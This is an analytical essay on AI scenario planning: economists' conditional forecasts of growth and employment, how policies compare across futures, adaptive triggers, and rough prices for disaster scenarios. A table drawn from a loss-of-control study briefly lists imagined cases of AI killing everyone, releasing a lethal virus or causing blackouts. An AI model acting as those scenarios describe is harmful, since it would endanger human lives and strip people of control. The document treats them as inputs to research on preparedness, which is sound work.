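In the scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it is as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios don't specify how widely people use AI, so respondents had to judge that themselves.

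Respondents imagined a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing the scenario closest to reality, and gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice. They then forecast each economic outcome four times, once with no assumption about AI and once for each scenario. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6 per cent, the moderate one 47.4 per cent and the rapid one 14.0 per cent. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 under these scenarios were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 per cent a year. Weighting these forecasts by the probabilities gives about 2.5 per cent, the same as their median forecast with no assumption about AI. The match suggests that the economists' answers are internally consistent, though medians do not have to combine this way.

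### Modest growth from very capable AI

The other groups rated rapid progress as hardly more likely. AI experts gave it an average probability of 16.1 per cent, superforecasters 12.6 and the public 18.1. The next table gives median forecasts in per cent. Growth is the yearly average over the preceding five years, participation is the share of adults who work or are looking for work, and wealth is the share owned by the richest tenth of households.

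| Group and assumption | Growth, 2030 / 2050 | Participation, 2030 / 2050 | Wealth share, 2030 / 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, no assumption | 2.5 / 2.5 | 61.0 / 58.3 | 73.2 / 75.0 |
| Economists, rapid | 3.3 / 3.5 | 59.3 / 55.0 | 75.0 / 80.0 |
| AI experts, rapid | 3.7 / 5.3 | 60.0 / 54.0 | 75.0 / 80.1 |
| Superforecasters, rapid | 3.7 / 4.0 | 59.0 / 54.6 | 74.4 / 75.0 |
| Public, rapid | 3.5 / 4.5 | 60.2 / 58.0 | 75.0 / 80.0 |

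In the rapid scenario, the median growth forecast for 2050 is around 4 per cent among economists and AI experts together, and 3.5 per cent among economists alone. The first figure comes from the abstract of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by Karger and colleagues, and the second from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary with the same title.

The abstract also attributes about 10 million lost jobs to AI. In the rapid scenario, economists expect labour force participation to fall by 7 points, from 62 per cent in February 2026 to 55 per cent in 2050. In the slow scenario, they expect it to fall by 2.8 points, mainly because the population is ageing. The difference of 4.2 points is about 60 per cent of the fall in the rapid scenario and amounts to 11 million people. Karger and colleagues round these figures down to half and 10 million. They point out that worlds with rapid and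 slow AI progress may also differ in other ways.

The surveyed economists expect unemployment of only 6 per cent in the rapid scenario, in both 2030 and 2050, whereas it rises above recession levels in GO-Science's most capable scenario. The economists' forecast is consistent with people leaving the workforce, because those who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. A government that used the unemployment rate to trigger emergency help might therefore miss millions of them.

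Growth of 3.5 per cent is also far below the rates of over 20 per cent that GATE can produce. The economists most often explained that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity much. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. These are good reasons to doubt GATE's dates, but AI may spread faster than electricity did, because AI agents can help firms install and use it, as they do in the IMF's runaway scenario.

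The range of possible outcomes around the medians is wide. Pooling the economists' full forecasts for the rapid scenario gave about a 14 per cent chance that participation would be below 45 per cent in 2050. That probability is more useful for stress-testing a pension system than the median forecast of 55 per cent.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Two economists may forecast different growth because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, or about what it will do to the economy. In a 2025 review of growth forecasts, Tom Cunningham concluded that people disagreed mainly about AI progress. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts (their average squared distance from the mean).

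The researchers fitted bell curves to each person's low, middle and high growth figures, one for the rapid scenario and one for the forecast that assumed no particular scenario. From these they worked out the growth each person must expect if progress is not rapid, which merges the slow and moderate scenarios into one. For example, someone who expects 2.5 per cent growth overall, and gives a 10 per cent chance to a rapid scenario with 4 per cent growth, must expect about 2.3 per cent otherwise.

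Karger and colleagues illustrate the rest with two invented forecasters. Anna, as we may call one of them, gives the rapid scenario 40 per cent and expects growth of 8 per cent in it and 2 per cent otherwise. Ben gives it 10 per cent and expects 6 per cent in it and 2.4 per cent otherwise. Both have a standard deviation (a measure of their own uncertainty) of 0.9 points in the rapid scenario and 0.6 points otherwise. The average probability of rapid progress is 25 per cent, and the variance has four parts:

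- **Own uncertainty within a scenario:** 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
- **Disagreement about growth given the scenario:** the variance between Anna's and Ben's expectations is 0.64 in the rapid scenario and 0.04 otherwise, so 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.19. (Anna counts for more in the rapid scenario because she thinks it likelier.)
- **Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen:** their combined expectations are 7.6 per cent with rapid progress and 2.24 per cent without it, a gap of 5.36 points. Multiplying the gap squared by the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9 gives 4.74.
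- **Disagreement about which scenario will happen:** each probability is 0.15 from their average, so 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65.

The total is 6.05. The table compares each part's share with the results for the real economists, in per cent.

| Source of variance | Anna and Ben | Economists, growth in 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8 | 78.7 | 56.7 |
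| Disagreement about outcomes given the scenario | 3.1 | 16.1 | 39.7 |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 78 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 11 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The economists' disagreement about AI's effects contributes roughly fifty times as much variance to their forecasts of growth in 2030 as their disagreement about how fast AI will progress. This is because they expect rapid progress to add little to growth, only about one percentage point if inferred from the published shares. An economist who raised the probability of rapid progress from 5 to 30 per cent would therefore expect only about 0.25 points more growth. But the middle half of forecasts for growth in the rapid scenario spans 1.6 points, from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent.

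If these economists are right, planners who argue mainly about timelines are neglecting the larger question of how the economy will respond to AI. Knowing for certain whether progress will be rapid would reduce the variance in growth forecasts for 2030 by only about 5 per cent on average. Evidence about how quickly firms adopt AI, and whether the people it displaces find other work, would probably help more. This supports the IMF's decision to hold technical progress fixed and vary adoption.

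The conclusion would change for someone who expects AI to transform growth. Anna and Ben expect a gap of more than five points between the scenarios, and for them the scenario accounts for 89 per cent of the variance. Timelines also determine how long a government has to prepare, whatever happens to growth. The 78.7 per cent includes uncertainty about recessions and wars, which better research on AI would not reduce.

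The method may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. In the rapid-progress scenario, one respondent might picture AI that barely qualifies, while another might picture AI that is far more capable. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work than in robotics.

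Merging the slow and moderate scenarios causes a similar problem. Economists who agreed about AI's effects but disagreed about whether slow or moderate progress was more likely would appear to disagree about economics. The merged scenario accounts for 10.5 of the 16.1 points, but the merging probably matters little because the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. Even if half the economists had ruled out slow progress and the other half had ruled out moderate progress, that gap would explain only about a third of the 10.5 points.

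### Six policies

Respondents also estimated the effect of each of six policies on its own, compared with a future with none of them. The table gives economists' median estimates for 2030 in the rapid scenario, in percentage points, and the share of economists and of the public who supported each policy.

| Policy | Effect on growth | Effect on participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
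|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.2 | +1 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Federal AI programme costing 0.4% of GDP a year | +0.2 | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | +2 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The retraining policy would pay up to $25,000 a year for courses for up to two years and let people in threatened industries retrain during working hours. When they made no assumption about AI, economists expected the policy to raise labor force participation by half a percentage point. One percentage point is about 2.76 million people, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

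How the policies rank depends on the measure. Guaranteed jobs do the most for labor force participation but have the least support among economists, many of whom expected the work to be unproductive. A basic income does worst on participation, but that measure treats a parent who can now afford to stay at home the same as a worker who has given up on finding a job. Before using these estimates, a government would have to decide whether to prioritize employment or the reduction of hardship.

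The IMF's participants and the AI Futures Project doubted that retraining would help if the occupations workers retrained for were also shrinking. The surveyed economists expect care and service jobs to grow from 46 per cent of the labour force to 57 per cent by 2050 in the rapid scenario, which would give retrained workers jobs to move into. But the robots in that scenario can do much household work faster than people, so the forecast makes sense only if the robots spread slowly or customers prefer human staff. Some of the economists warned that automation could outpace retraining.

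A median of zero can also conceal opposite views. Some economists thought that better unemployment insurance would keep people looking for work, while others thought it would let them put off taking a job. The package includes wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who accept a lower-paid job. Karger and colleagues cite a study of an American wage insurance scheme that shortened unemployment by more than three months. Such evidence could help settle part of the dispute, at least for job losses on the scale of past ones.

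The survey asked whether people supported each policy in general, so it doesn't show whether economists would still oppose a basic income if AI progress were rapid, which is when the case for one is strongest.

### Forecasting beyond experience

Economists' median forecasts for growth, labour force participation and wealth in the rapid scenario all have precedents in American history. The richest tenth last owned 80 per cent of wealth in 1939, and annual average participation was last below 60 per cent in the 1960s. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied too much on the past, because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside each question, and that the sample may not include the people who expect the most extreme progress.

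They answer doubts about the forecasts mainly by arguing that the numbers are precise enough to check, so people can learn over time whose judgement to trust. That works for the forecasts that make no assumption about AI. But only one scenario can be the closest match, so nobody will be able to check the forecasts for the other two. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges.

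Skill at forecasting other questions is an unreliable guide to accuracy about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did over the 18 months to October 2026, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. But someone who misjudged the technology could still be right about how slowly firms adopt it, and most of these economic forecasts depend on the pace of adoption.

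The survey also leaves out much of what governments worry about. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked a separate panel about catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarianism in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, with some questions conditional on AI progress.

### Is 14 per cent still reasonable?

An earlier figure of 23 per cent was the share of panellists whom experts expected to choose the rapid scenario, not the scenario's probability, as a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out. It therefore does not show that experts later became more sceptical of rapid progress. If everyone expects 23 per cent of a panel to choose the rapid scenario, the chance that it will be the most common choice could be close to zero. The institute corrected its wording.

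In February 2026, the institute put the newer question to that panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey. Different people answered the two surveys, and LEAP's economists also answered later on average, when AI was more capable.

Progress since then makes the 14 per cent look too low, and the 38.6 per cent for slow progress much too high. By METR's measurements, the best models had passed the slow scenario's standard for software by February 2026, almost five years early. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. All the forecasters in their group now expect that by the end of 2027 a company would probably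 rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. A panel might still not choose the rapid scenario in 2030, because that scenario requires robots to outdo most people at housework and in factories.

The conditional forecasts may stay useful for longer than the probabilities. LEAP's economists thought rapid progress more likely than the main survey's respondents did, but their median growth forecasts for that scenario were similar, at 3.0 per cent in 2030 and 4.0 per cent in 2050, compared with the main survey's 3.3 and 3.5. A planner can therefore keep the economists' growth forecasts and change the probability of each scenario. If the planner assigns 60 per cent to rapid progress, 35 to moderate and 5 to slow, expected growth to 2030 rises from about 2.5 to 3.0 per cent a year.

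## Whether responses should be tested across scenarios

The economists' forecasts include probabilities, so a planner can weight each scenario before comparing policies. Most other exercises don't assign probabilities, and several never compare policies. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, compared policies across its own five scenarios. For CFG's *AI Preparedness* (2026), seven staff members rated more than forty options for Europe, and the centre kept twenty that it judged useful in all five scenarios.

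| Case | Who chose the scenarios, and how many | Weights | What judged the responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | Staff, with expert advice: 5 | None | Officials working through a list of questions | No published verdict on a policy |
| IMF workshop | IMF staff and the Windfall Trust: 2 | None | Group discussion | Similar advice on both paths |
| RAND's games | RAND: 9 by Girven's early count | None | Players' requests, as analysts read them | Lists of missing capabilities and plans |
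| AI Futures Project | Its own writers: usually 1 at a time | Odds given separately | Whether the story holds together | A pause needs verification tools first |
| Mengesha and colleagues | The research team: 28 or 29 | Equal | The team's own ratings | Coordination leads under most rules |
| CFG | Its own researchers: 5 | None | Ratings by seven staff members | 20 options kept |
| Barnett and colleagues | The researchers: 3 stories for each of 3 harms | Equal | A language model | One policy did nearly three-quarters as much as eleven |
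| GATE | Whoever runs the model: any number | Optional | Equations that count only consumption | No published ranking of policies |
| Karger and colleagues | The researchers: 3 | Economists' probabilities | Forecasts by economists and others | Retraining has the most support |

Only the IMF workshop, the capability matrix and CFG's ratings assessed a list of responses in each of a set of different futures. (Barnett and colleagues' stories describe different harms in largely the same version of 2029.) All three relied on people's judgement of what each response would achieve, and none used probabilities.

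### Responses that keep coming up

Nearly every group wants more technical staff inside government. CFG proposes hiring AI experts at close to industry pay, and players in several RAND games asked for people who could assess an AI system quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), which followed a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol, also lists independent testing among the American government's options.

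Early warning is almost as popular. The IMF's participants wanted to track AI adoption in near real time, RAND's players wanted to track jobs in the same way, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests signposts based on what AI can do, such as automating research. Coordination came first in most of the rankings by Mengesha and colleagues, and the federation proposes a central office modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Smith and colleagues found that players in the Robot Insurgency games wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis began. Stronger cyberdefences, tools for verifying agreements and tax systems that could withstand a fall in employment each appear in at least two of the exercises.

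Licences, pauses and limits on training do not recur in this way. The popular responses add to what a government knows or can do. They cost taxpayers money but require little of AI companies.

The agreement would be stronger evidence if the groups had reached it separately, but many of them know one another's work. In March 2026, Mengesha argued that coordination was the most neglected part of AI governance, and five months later a team Mengesha led rated coordination highly. That team took some of the capabilities on its list from earlier response plans, including one whose lead author, Boudreaux, also worked on RAND's Robot Insurgency games. CFG drew many of its options from a report that its researchers wrote with RAND Europe and several universities. While writing its scenarios, CFG also sought comments from the AI Futures Project and joined a study group founded by Convergence Analysis,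 which also works on AI scenarios.

RAND experts also attended the federation's meeting, and the organisers had asked participants for "no-regrets" actions, so their agreement on some is unsurprising. The IMF's economists have a different profession and different concerns, so their support for better monitoring comes closest to independent confirmation, although people from RAND attended that workshop too.

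### What wide testing gains

If a planner has five scenarios and gives the most likely one a 35 per cent chance, a plan that works only in that scenario will fail about two times in three. Mengesha and colleagues add that even the most likely scenario probably won't arrive as described. This is a good argument for considering many futures, but it does not show that planners should leave out probabilities, because someone who maximises expected value also considers every future and weights each by its probability.

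Plans made for one future can also work badly in others. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. The paper also points out that rules tend to be harder to change than people expect. However, a failure picked in hindsight does not show how often narrow plans fail, and a narrow plan may do much more good than a broad one if the future it was made for arrives.

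The most useful argument for testing responses across scenarios is that people disagree about the odds. Convergence Analysis cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts debated the risk of human extinction for months without converging. A government that waited for such groups to agree might never act.

Officials may not need to agree on how likely each scenario is to support the same response. In the invented table of losses, a government could wait, prepare broadly or restrict AI early. Suppose everyone gives continued progress a 30 per cent chance but disagrees about how to split the other 70 per cent between slow progress and a take-off. Preparing broadly has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of a take-off is between 2 and about 44 per cent, so an official who puts that chance at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 40 per cent can both support it.

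The two officials would still disagree about how much to spend. Compared with waiting, preparing reduces the expected loss by 1.5 points for the first official (from 17 to 15.5) and by 19 points for the second (from 52 to 33). Lists of robust responses usually don't address this disagreement.

### Remote futures, weak options and harmful ones

Treating the scenarios equally gives them equal weights, which in the three-column table means a one-in-three chance of a take-off. An official who thinks the chance is 1 per cent would do better to wait, and has no reason to accept a recommendation that assumes 33 per cent. Sniedovich, a critic of several robust methods, warns in *Responsible decision-making in the face of severe uncertainty* that worst-case rules can lead to extremely conservative decisions.

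The officials can largely meet this objection by using rough probabilities. They need only judge whether the chance of a take-off is between 2 and 44 per cent, which is much easier than deciding whether it is 11 or 12 per cent. The two-state split of Boston's climates that Helgeson discusses has the same advantage.

Planners should be more careful about using probabilities to exclude scenarios. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead or that officials rate as less likely than once in 100,000 years. A novel risk from AI could fall outside those limits because nobody had a good basis for estimating its timing or likelihood.

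Another objection is that a response can help in every scenario but do too little in the ones that matter most. CFG recommends partnerships with countries such as Japan and Canada, but expects them to have only moderate value in a take-off, when events would outpace diplomacy. Coordination had the same problem in the capability matrix, where it ranked lower once a response had to change the course of a crisis.

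Planners can avoid this by testing a set of responses together. A government might appoint a lead agency because having one helps in most crises, and add a way to cut off a deployed AI model because that could end a few of the worst. It would then look for scenarios in which the two together still fail. If it had judged each response by its average performance across scenarios, it might have dropped the cut-off before considering the combination.

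Sets of responses can become expensive, however. CFG's twenty options range from European insolvency law to semiconductor policy. CFG warns against picking single items because some depend on others, and says that carrying out part of the plan may not deliver even part of the benefit. Its summary and conclusion each name six options as very urgent, but only four appear in both lists. A minister who could afford only six would have to choose between the lists.

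The third difficulty is that a policy may help in one future and do damage in another. CFG wants special zones where companies can build data centres with faster permits, since Europe has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. This would make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers if a few companies dominated AI. In an arms race, the extra computing power might also speed up the race. Tom Davidson makes a similar objection to letting chips accumulate under the AI Futures Project's plan. CFG judges policies mainly by how they affect Europe's strategic position. Someone who judged them by the risk of losing control of AI could oppose the zones.

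Testing across scenarios reveals such conflicts but does not resolve them. Convergence Analysis accepts that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners must then decide which group is more likely. It also warns against testing one factor at a time, because preferences about one factor can depend on another. For example, people might prefer advanced AI to arrive in twenty years rather than five if making it safe is hard, but in five years if making it safe is easy.

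### "No regret" and what it costs

Taken literally, a no-regret response is at least as good as every alternative in every scenario. Few responses that cost money meet this standard, because there is usually some future in which the government would have done better to spend nothing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, uses a more accurate term. A low-regret response costs little in futures where it isn't needed.

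Winter and Bullock offer the most ambitious defence of such responses. Under their strategy, which they call radical optionality, governments avoid heavy regulation for now and build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. Winter and Bullock accept that most of this would be redundant if AI progress levelled off, but they think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on it, because a 5 per cent chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would repay the cost a thousand times over.

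That is an expected-value argument. For a $1 billion programme with a 5 per cent chance of success to repay its cost a thousandfold on average, success would have to be worth $20 trillion. A benefit of that size is conceivable if the programme helps to prevent a catastrophe, but supporters of many other programmes could claim the same. The argument does not show which programmes should get the few specialists qualified to run them.

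*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction, identifies the same weakness, that someone who points to a possible catastrophe can defend almost any amount of precautionary spending. It also notes that the harm from excessive caution is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Winter and Bullock try to avoid that harm by postponing most regulation, which leaves taxpayers to bear nearly all the expense. Their argument therefore supports a modest testing agency much better than it supports unlimited spending.

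### Plans held ready

A government can adopt some useful policies now without knowing when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on that date. Technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of AI progress and forums for international coordination are worth having whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it being some way off.

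They would also use different evidence for different fields. Security policy should respond to what an AI system can do in tests before its release, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Policies on jobs can wait for measurable effects on employment and wages, if the government has already built the means to respond. Support for research and computing should continue whatever the timeline. This last recommendation follows from the report's aim of keeping the United States in the lead. A planner who expected to need an agreed slowdown would make the support conditional.

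Policies for near and distant AI can differ greatly. Dean Ball (2025), in *How I Approach AI Policy*, distinguishes "really good LLMs", meaning better versions of today's language models, from future systems that can pursue goals over long periods and keep learning from experience. Ball thinks governments can deal with the language models by adapting existing laws and institutions, but that the future systems might require people to rethink almost every institution. Ball guessed that developers would first build these systems between 2029 and 2035, but would not have been very surprised by a much earlier or later date.

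A single policy halfway between those two worlds might suit neither, because it would burden ordinary software while doing little about systems that could run projects on their own. Ball's distinction suggests keeping two plans and watching for the abilities that separate the two worlds. METR's measurements of software tasks show that one of those abilities, working for long periods without help, has already advanced a long way.

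Water planners have a method for organising such plans, called adaptive policy pathways, which has influenced Dutch flood protection. It works roughly as follows:

1. Planners set an objective, such as keeping a town dry, and list actions that could achieve it.
2. They estimate the conditions in which each action would stop being enough. A flood wall might cope with a sea-level rise of up to 50 centimetres.
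3. They map which actions could follow which, and avoid early steps that would block useful later ones, such as building houses where a higher wall may have to go.
4. They choose something to monitor and set a trigger early enough to leave time for the next action.

The planners do not have to know when the sea will rise by 50 centimetres. The date may differ by decades between scenarios, but the wall fails at the same level in all of them. For AI, a government could agree what it would do at a given level of job losses even while its advisers disagreed about when losses would reach that level.

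### When progress outruns the trigger

The method depends on having enough time between the trigger and the point of failure. In the invented country with 30 million jobs, suppose retraining is enough until AI displaces 2.5 per cent of jobs a year, after which the government also needs a wage subsidy. If job losses grow at a steady rate, the right trigger is:

2.5 per cent ÷ 2^(time needed to start the subsidy ÷ doubling time of job losses)

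| Job losses double every | Trigger if the subsidy takes 18 months to start | Trigger if it takes 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.88 per cent | 2.10 per cent |
| 6 months | 0.31 per cent | 1.77 per cent |
| 3 months | 0.04 per cent | 1.25 per cent |

If displacement doubles every three months and the response is slow to start, the government would have to act when AI had displaced about 12,000 people in a year. Ordinary changes in the job market would hide a number that small, and a trigger set that low would often cause false alarms. If parliament has already passed the law and officials have tested the payment system, the government can wait for 1.25 per cent, or 375,000 people, which is much easier to detect. Cutting the start-up time therefore makes triggers far more useful in fast scenarios, without requiring a better forecast.

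The triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest may leave governments little time to prepare. One is when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, which should lead governments to reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress. Starting from METR's figure of 12 hours in February 2026, task length would reach two working weeks (80 hours) in September 2027 if it doubled every seven months. If it doubled every four months, the rate Britain's business secretary cited, it would reach that length in January 2027, nine months after the RAND report came out. Sarma and colleagues expect better unemployment insurance, retraining and portable benefits to take years to prepare, so a government that waited for the trigger before starting would probably be too late.

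People may also ignore a trigger or argue about whether AI has reached it. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans but warn against treating them as trip wires that start a response automatically. They note that AI has passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and that no single one changed policy dramatically. Their caution is reasonable because the right response may depend on details nobody could foresee. But reassessing a plan uses up some of the time the trigger was supposed to provide.

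AI companies have had trouble with the thresholds that trigger action under their safety policies. Mengesha and colleagues report that these thresholds differ between companies, that outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one, and that Anthropic now makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. A promise that seemed firm when a threshold was distant can become hard to keep as the threshold gets closer.

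Governments could reduce the delay by agreeing beforehand that a temporary measure will start automatically and expire unless legislators renew it. This would suit measures that are fairly easy to reverse, such as a wage subsidy or a requirement for extra testing, but not a ban on training larger models or a new international inspection system, which might take years to arrange and be hard to undo. In a fast take-off, a government might have to commit to such a ban or inspection system before any trigger had clearly been met. It would then need at least a rough estimate of how likely the take-off was, and would have to accept the consequences if it was wrong.

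## What cannot be concluded without calibrated impact models

To decide whether to act before a take-off has clearly begun, a government needs to estimate how likely a take-off is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm each response would prevent. Nobody has checked an impact model of advanced AI against outcomes of that kind. Without such a check, planners can still reach some useful conclusions, but not most of the ones a finance ministry would ask for.

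### Why the models remain unchecked

Modellers have no past take-off to learn from. Sarma and colleagues describe the same problem for predictions of when AGI will arrive, which nobody can check until it arrives. They also cite an analysis of 95 AI forecasts in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not be good at predicting the arrival of AGI, and short-term accuracy may not distinguish one group of forecasters from another. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and subject experts, about long-term risks to humanity. Only 38 of its 172 questions have known answers so far, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on those 38,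 according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their records therefore give a government little reason to prefer one group's view of the distant risks.

Outsiders could at least check whether a model does what its builders intended. But single teams or individuals built most of the influential models of AI progress, and Sarma and colleagues found no systematic effort to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or try other assumptions. Such an effort would probably have caught the conflicting values in GATE's paper and documentation.

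Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore's observation about the pace of progress in computer chips became a shared plan for the industry. Companies worked to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to, and their work is part of why it remained accurate. A forecast of an AI take-off might attract money that brings the take-off closer, or alarm governments into preventing it. If they prevented it, analysts would struggle to tell whether the warning had worked or had been a false alarm.

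Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of six kinds of evidence about AI's future. They give trends in computing power and investment a high rating, but they give forecasts of economic impact a low one because researchers in different disciplines disagree and nobody knows how fast AI will spread. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate it will prove.

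### How bad a take-off would have to be

The invented table of losses shows how much depends on the missing numbers. The loss from waiting is 0 if AI progress is slow, 40 if it continues and 100 in a take-off. The corresponding losses are 10, 20 and 60 for preparing broadly, and 40, 30 and 35 for restricting AI early. Suppose the loss of 100 is uncertain, and call it L.

Compared with preparing, waiting saves 10 if progress is slow, but costs an extra 20 if progress continues and an extra L − 60 in a take-off. With probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, waiting has the lower expected loss as long as:

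0.05 × (L − 60) < 0.80 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5

This is where the limit of 160 given earlier comes from. The limit is very sensitive to the chance of a take-off. In this table, the chance of continued progress stays at 15 per cent.

| Chance of a take-off | Waiting beats preparing while L is below |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 600 |
| 5 per cent | 160 |
| 10 per cent | 105 |
| 20 per cent | 77.5 |

If advisers put the chance between 1 and 10 per cent and L between 80 and 700, the expected-loss rule could support either response.

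Minimax regret needs no probabilities, and it makes the choice between waiting and preparing fairly easy. The largest regret from waiting is L − 35 or 20, whichever is greater, and the largest regret from preparing is 25, so preparing does better once L exceeds 60. Preparing would also cost 60 in a take-off, so officials need only agree that waiting would be worse in that case.

To choose between preparing and restricting, officials have to agree on how much worse preparing would do in a take-off, because the rule switches to restricting once preparing's loss there passes 75. They therefore have to measure the damage from a take-off and the harm from needless restrictions in the same unit.

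The worst-case rule needs less information because it uses only the order of the losses. But someone still has to decide whether restricting AI unnecessarily would be worse than a take-off for which the country had prepared. Ruling out dominated responses would require only a ranking of the responses within each scenario, but no response in this table is dominated.

### Prices for imagined disasters

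*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research, shows how researchers estimate such losses without data. The team went through 130 publications and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 had outcomes specific enough for the losses to be estimated. For these, the team looked for an existing estimate or a comparable event, and did a rough calculation where needed. The table gives some of the results.

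| Published scenario | Basis for the price | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | $50,000 a life, averaged with the world's total wealth | $543.5 trillion |
| AI releases a highly lethal virus | 25 to 35 per cent of people die, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion |
| People have to shut down an automated economy | First three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion |
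| A security system locks Americans out of vital computers | A severe hurricane hitting the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
| AI causes blackouts in America and the EU | 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion |
| An email assistant makes people distrustful | One percentage point more American adults with an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion a year |

The hurricane estimate is the average of two very different numbers. The cost would have been $1.28 trillion if the whole United States had suffered as New York and New Jersey did from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and $25.4 trillion if it had suffered as Puerto Rico did from Hurricane Maria in 2017. Hurricanes also destroy buildings, whereas a faulty security system would leave most of them standing.

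The figure for extinction has a different problem, which is that half of it implies a larger population than the 8 billion people assumed for the lethal virus. That half comes from a $600 trillion estimate by the legal scholar Richard Posner, which implies 12 billion people at $50,000 a life. For 8 billion people, the same method gives $400 trillion.

Errors of this size matter little for sorting scenarios into three broad classes, as Stix and colleagues wanted to do. The lowest class ends at $1.4 billion, based on a threshold that American officials used for a national-level event, and the highest contains only extinction. The researchers plot costs on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, where a tenfold error moves a scenario by less than seven points. Their least costly scenario, a theft of about $3 billion, would still be above the lower boundary if the AI stole only $2 billion.

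The cost estimates are much less suitable for choosing a response. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely the scenarios are. They also estimate the cost of each disaster as its author described it, not how much lower that cost would be if a government had prepared. Even perfect estimates of this kind would give the losses for only one level of preparation, so a government could not use them to compare responses.

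### The unsettled damage function in climate economics

Climate economists have decades of records on weather and output in many countries, and rival teams that test one another's work. They still disagree about the damage function, the part of an integrated assessment model that converts warming into lost output. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls the damage function the most contested element in the literature on these models.

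DICE is the most widely used of the models. For its 2023 version, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) reports a loss of 1.6 per cent of output at 3°C of warming, based on a review of published studies. Barrage and Nordhaus added 1 per cent for tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and 0.5 per cent by judgement for effects that the studies left out or could not yet measure reliably. Nearly half of the 3.1 per cent total therefore comes from outside the review. The damage coefficient is almost twice as large as in the 2016 version.

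Other estimates are much higher. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta, 2023) puts the loss at 10 to 12 per cent of output for the same 3°C, without counting tipping points, health or lost biodiversity.

The shape of the curve is also in dispute. In DICE, damage grows with the square of the temperature increase, so 6°C of warming would cost about 12 per cent of output. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes a steeper curve, proposed by the economist Martin Weitzman, in which 6°C costs half of all output. Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated their curve only up to 4°C and advise against using it above that. The world has warmed much less than 6°C, so existing records cannot show which curve is right at that level. Similarly, several years of data on AI that assists office workers might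 fit two models equally well, even if the models made opposite predictions about AI that replaces those workers.

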